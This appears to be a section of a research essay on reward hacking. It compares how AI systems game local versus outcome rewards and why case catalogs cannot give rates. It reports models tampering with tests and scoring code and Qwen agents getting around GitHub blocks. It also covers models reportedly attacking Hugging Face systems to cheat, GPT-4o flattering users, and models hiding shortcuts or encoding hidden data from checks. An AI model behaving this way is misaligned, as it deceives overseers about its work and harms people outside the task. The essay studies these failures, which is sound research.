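A robotic claw's reward for grasping an object came from a person who repeatedly watched two video clips and chose the one that was closer to the goal. The person saw the scene from only one angle, so the claw learned to appear to hold the object by moving between it and the camera. The researchers fixed this without dividing the reward, by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

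Coding models can produce a false result by interfering with the program that checks their work. METR found that recent models had tried to change tests or scoring code, or to find an existing answer that the scoring program used for comparison. When METR tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, it found such attempts in 0.7 percent of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. They were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried to cheat in every run.

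METR suggests several reasons for this gap. The model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which made it easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to that option. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different software to connect the model to its tools. The type of score may have contributed too. Many HCAST scores are pass-or-fail and none can exceed 1, so cheating can't beat a fully successful honest attempt. When a score rewards speed without a limit, a program that fakes its running time can beat any honest one.

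Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, o3 often knew what its designers wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans fit the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference on one task, where it planned to cheat in 80 percent of 20 attempts with the original instructions. The rate was still 80 percent when METR asked it not to cheat, and 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended (results reproduced in Rogero 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). One attempt in 20 changes the rate by 5 points, so these results don't show that the second request increased cheating.

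People who attempted METR's tasks for comparison could also earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. They did have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them.

These tests don't directly show which reward led o3 to cheat. METR points out that the model received no reward for its scores in the evaluation, and treats the behavior as evidence that cheating had earned reward during training, in settings that probably resembled the tests. Placing o3 under outcome rewards in the table is therefore an inference.

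Training itself provides more direct evidence. Rogero quotes written reasoning in which OpenAI models, during training, planned to pass tests without doing the work the tests were meant to check. He also reports that the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub to prevent cheating, and that its agents then tried other commands to get around the block.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that on a test of cheating with tools, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of cases and a related model, R1-Zero, in 13.9 percent. This suggests that R1-Zero's training on rule-based outcome rewards increased cheating. No third version was trained on step rewards, so the comparison can't show whether they would have increased cheating less.

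Some of the 2026 cases are harder to classify. Rogero describes a review in which Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at real software problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63 percent of its successes, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A retrieved solution may work perfectly well for someone who only wants a bug fixed, but anyone trying to measure or train the model's ability to fix bugs learns very little from the passed test. As with the chess explanations in the first section, whether this is gaming depends on what the designers wanted.

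An outcome reward also doesn't discourage harmful ways of getting the result. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Their score would have measured only whether they had the answers. The attack harmed people outside the task, and this kind of gaming would have been possible however the designers divided the credit for correct answers.

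If training penalizes the visible signs of cheating, a drop in those signs may not mean that the model cheats less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often, but the run did not show that it took fewer.

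### Adding a signal to an existing reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

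A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

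This can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose, using invented scores, that a candid answer gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average, the flattering answer gets the higher reward when feedback has more than a third of the weight. Both signals may be useful, and a small weight on feedback could improve other answers. The mistake is in the weighting, as it was when the principal paid equally for the outcome and for a score that was easy to fake.

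OpenAI's evidence for this explanation is limited. It called the explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison that removed only the feedback signal.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. Results on OpenAI's standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But those user trials were measured partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If training on that reward had led the model to please users at the expense of something else, the ratings would have shown an improvement. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

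OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the second case, which began with a harmless habit. The company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1. The habit was most common when users chose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

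OpenAI trained a personality for its model with a reward for playful, nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets its researchers examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without those words. The reward was local because it scored one quality of an answer. The grader gave these words too much credit as a sign of that quality, and the model learned to use them.

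The habit also spread outside the setting where the reward applied. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's own answers as examples to imitate. It found many such mentions in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5.

The formulas in earlier sections calculate a local reward's effect only on the work that earns it, but in this case a reward for one personality also changed answers to which it was never applied. This complicates the advice to give a doubtful signal a small weight. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still had the habit.

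### Whether local and outcome rewards fail differently

The cases suggest that systems game local rewards by collecting them repeatedly and outcome rewards by producing a false result. The bicycle, the boat, the StarCraft army, the NetHack players and the padded solutions that earned more under summed step scores are examples of the first. The claw and the coding models are examples of the second.

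Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot to lift one toy brick and place it on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's underside, which should have risen when the robot picked the brick up. The robot instead learned to flip the brick over, which also raised the underside. A single flip was enough to give a false sign of progress, so the robot didn't need to repeat it. The model that answered a math problem with one empty sentence met its step grader's standard in a similar way.

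The two added signals are also hard to classify. Users who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up presumably did like it, so the answer had the quality that signal measured. The model achieved that quality at the expense of others, which is closer to the neglect economists expect when workers are paid for only some of their tasks.

An agent can also game an outcome reward by collecting it more than once. The block-pushing agent in the MONA experiments did this and also falsified what the camera recorded, which it had to do to collect the reward again.

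Dharna and colleagues describe another mixed case in PAIRED, a method for generating practice tasks. One agent designs a task and two others attempt it. The designer earns the difference between the two players' total rewards, which should encourage tasks that are hard for one player but possible for the other. In a robotics version, the designer seemed to recognize which player it was facing and applied stronger forces to one. Each total was a sum of local rewards, but the agents gamed the difference between the totals instead of collecting any one local reward repeatedly. The researchers did not fully establish how the designer told the players apart.

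The two forms of gaming depend on different weaknesses. Repeated collection requires a reward that the system can earn again without losing what it earned before, while a false result succeeds only if the grader can't distinguish it from a real one. Local rewards can have both weaknesses. An outcome reward that a system can earn only once per attempt has only the second, but exploiting it can bring in the whole reward at once, so an outcome reward can't rule out severe gaming.

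A check on an intermediate result can miss a false one. CycleGAN, an image-translation method, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into photographs. Training compared the final photograph with the original, and a second model checked whether the map looked like a real one. The maps passed, but the system had hidden details of the photograph in them as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case, it reproduced black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain gray. The check on the map didn't prevent this because the second model didn't detect the pattern. CycleGAN wasn't trained by reinforcement learning, but its training similarly favored outputs that satisfied both checks, even if it hadn't learned the intended translation.

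### Why catalogs of cases can't give rates

Five of the nine rows in the table involve local rewards, but this doesn't show that local rewards are gamed more often. To calculate a rate, we would also need to count the systems that could have gamed their reward but didn't, and catalogs rarely include those.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compiled the best-known catalog, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, by combining several existing lists. It covers only clear hacks, such as a boat that drives in circles, and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. This makes the examples more convincing, but it excludes much of what the theory of multitask pay predicts, such as a model giving slightly less attention to an unrewarded quality.

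Dharna and colleagues also chose cases selectively, looking for surprising behavior that emerged while researchers were pursuing something else and mostly leaving out staged tests of whether a model would misbehave. Their collection is good evidence that such behavior occurs in many kinds of research, but it can't show how often.

Selective reporting could even reverse a comparison. Suppose gaming occurs in 2 percent of 1,000 projects that use local rewards and 10 percent of 100 projects that use outcome rewards, giving 20 local cases and 10 outcome cases. Suppose researchers publish half the local cases, because failures like a boat circling in flames are easy to notice and fun to describe, but only a tenth of the outcome cases, because a false success is hard to tell from a real one. The catalog would then contain 10 local cases and one outcome case, although gaming was five times as common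 with outcome rewards.

Even deliberate searches for gaming miss cases. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared two ways of finding candidates for people to review: looking for suspiciously high scores and using an AI monitor. Together they found five cases of cheating, of which the score search caught three and the monitor four. Both may have missed others. Looking for high scores also wouldn't work on most pass-or-fail tasks, where a cheat and an honest success get the same score.

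Researchers occasionally report that gaming failed to appear. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how models learn to cheat. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, however, a small Qwen 3 model came to cheat in most attempts when every problem had the same loophole. The same family of models can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the loopholes researchers provide.

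The two groups of examples also come from different periods. Most of the famous cases with local rewards involve agents from before 2022 that learned a single game or movement from scratch. Most of the cases with outcome rewards involve language models from 2025 and 2026 that can read code and reason about how someone will score their work. A difference between the groups could come from the rewards, the tasks or the models' abilities.

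Greater ability doesn't have a consistent effect on cheating either. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models were an exception in the other. A third study found that more capable models cheated less overall.

Standard tests solve part of this problem by counting every attempt. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan ran leading models through the same 25 scenarios and found cheating rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates describe finished models on one set of tasks. The differences between them can't be attributed to sparse or dense rewards, because the models also differ in data, size and safety training.

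*EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling findings about reward hacking into a single rate. It recommends that a report state what counts as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, who decided what was cheating, and whether the behavior continues after the loophole is closed. To compare rewards, researchers would also need to record how the developers trained the model, which outside evaluators usually can't establish.

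Even large collections of cases seldom sort them by kind of reward. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines material from eleven public datasets and sorts it into six categories of behavior, such as exploiting a grader's stylistic preferences, passing a check without a real solution, and altering the scoring mechanism. These categories are useful for building detectors, but the same behavior can occur under different kinds of reward. For example, a model might add empty superlatives to a recommendation letter to meet one criterion in a rubric or to raise a single overall score.
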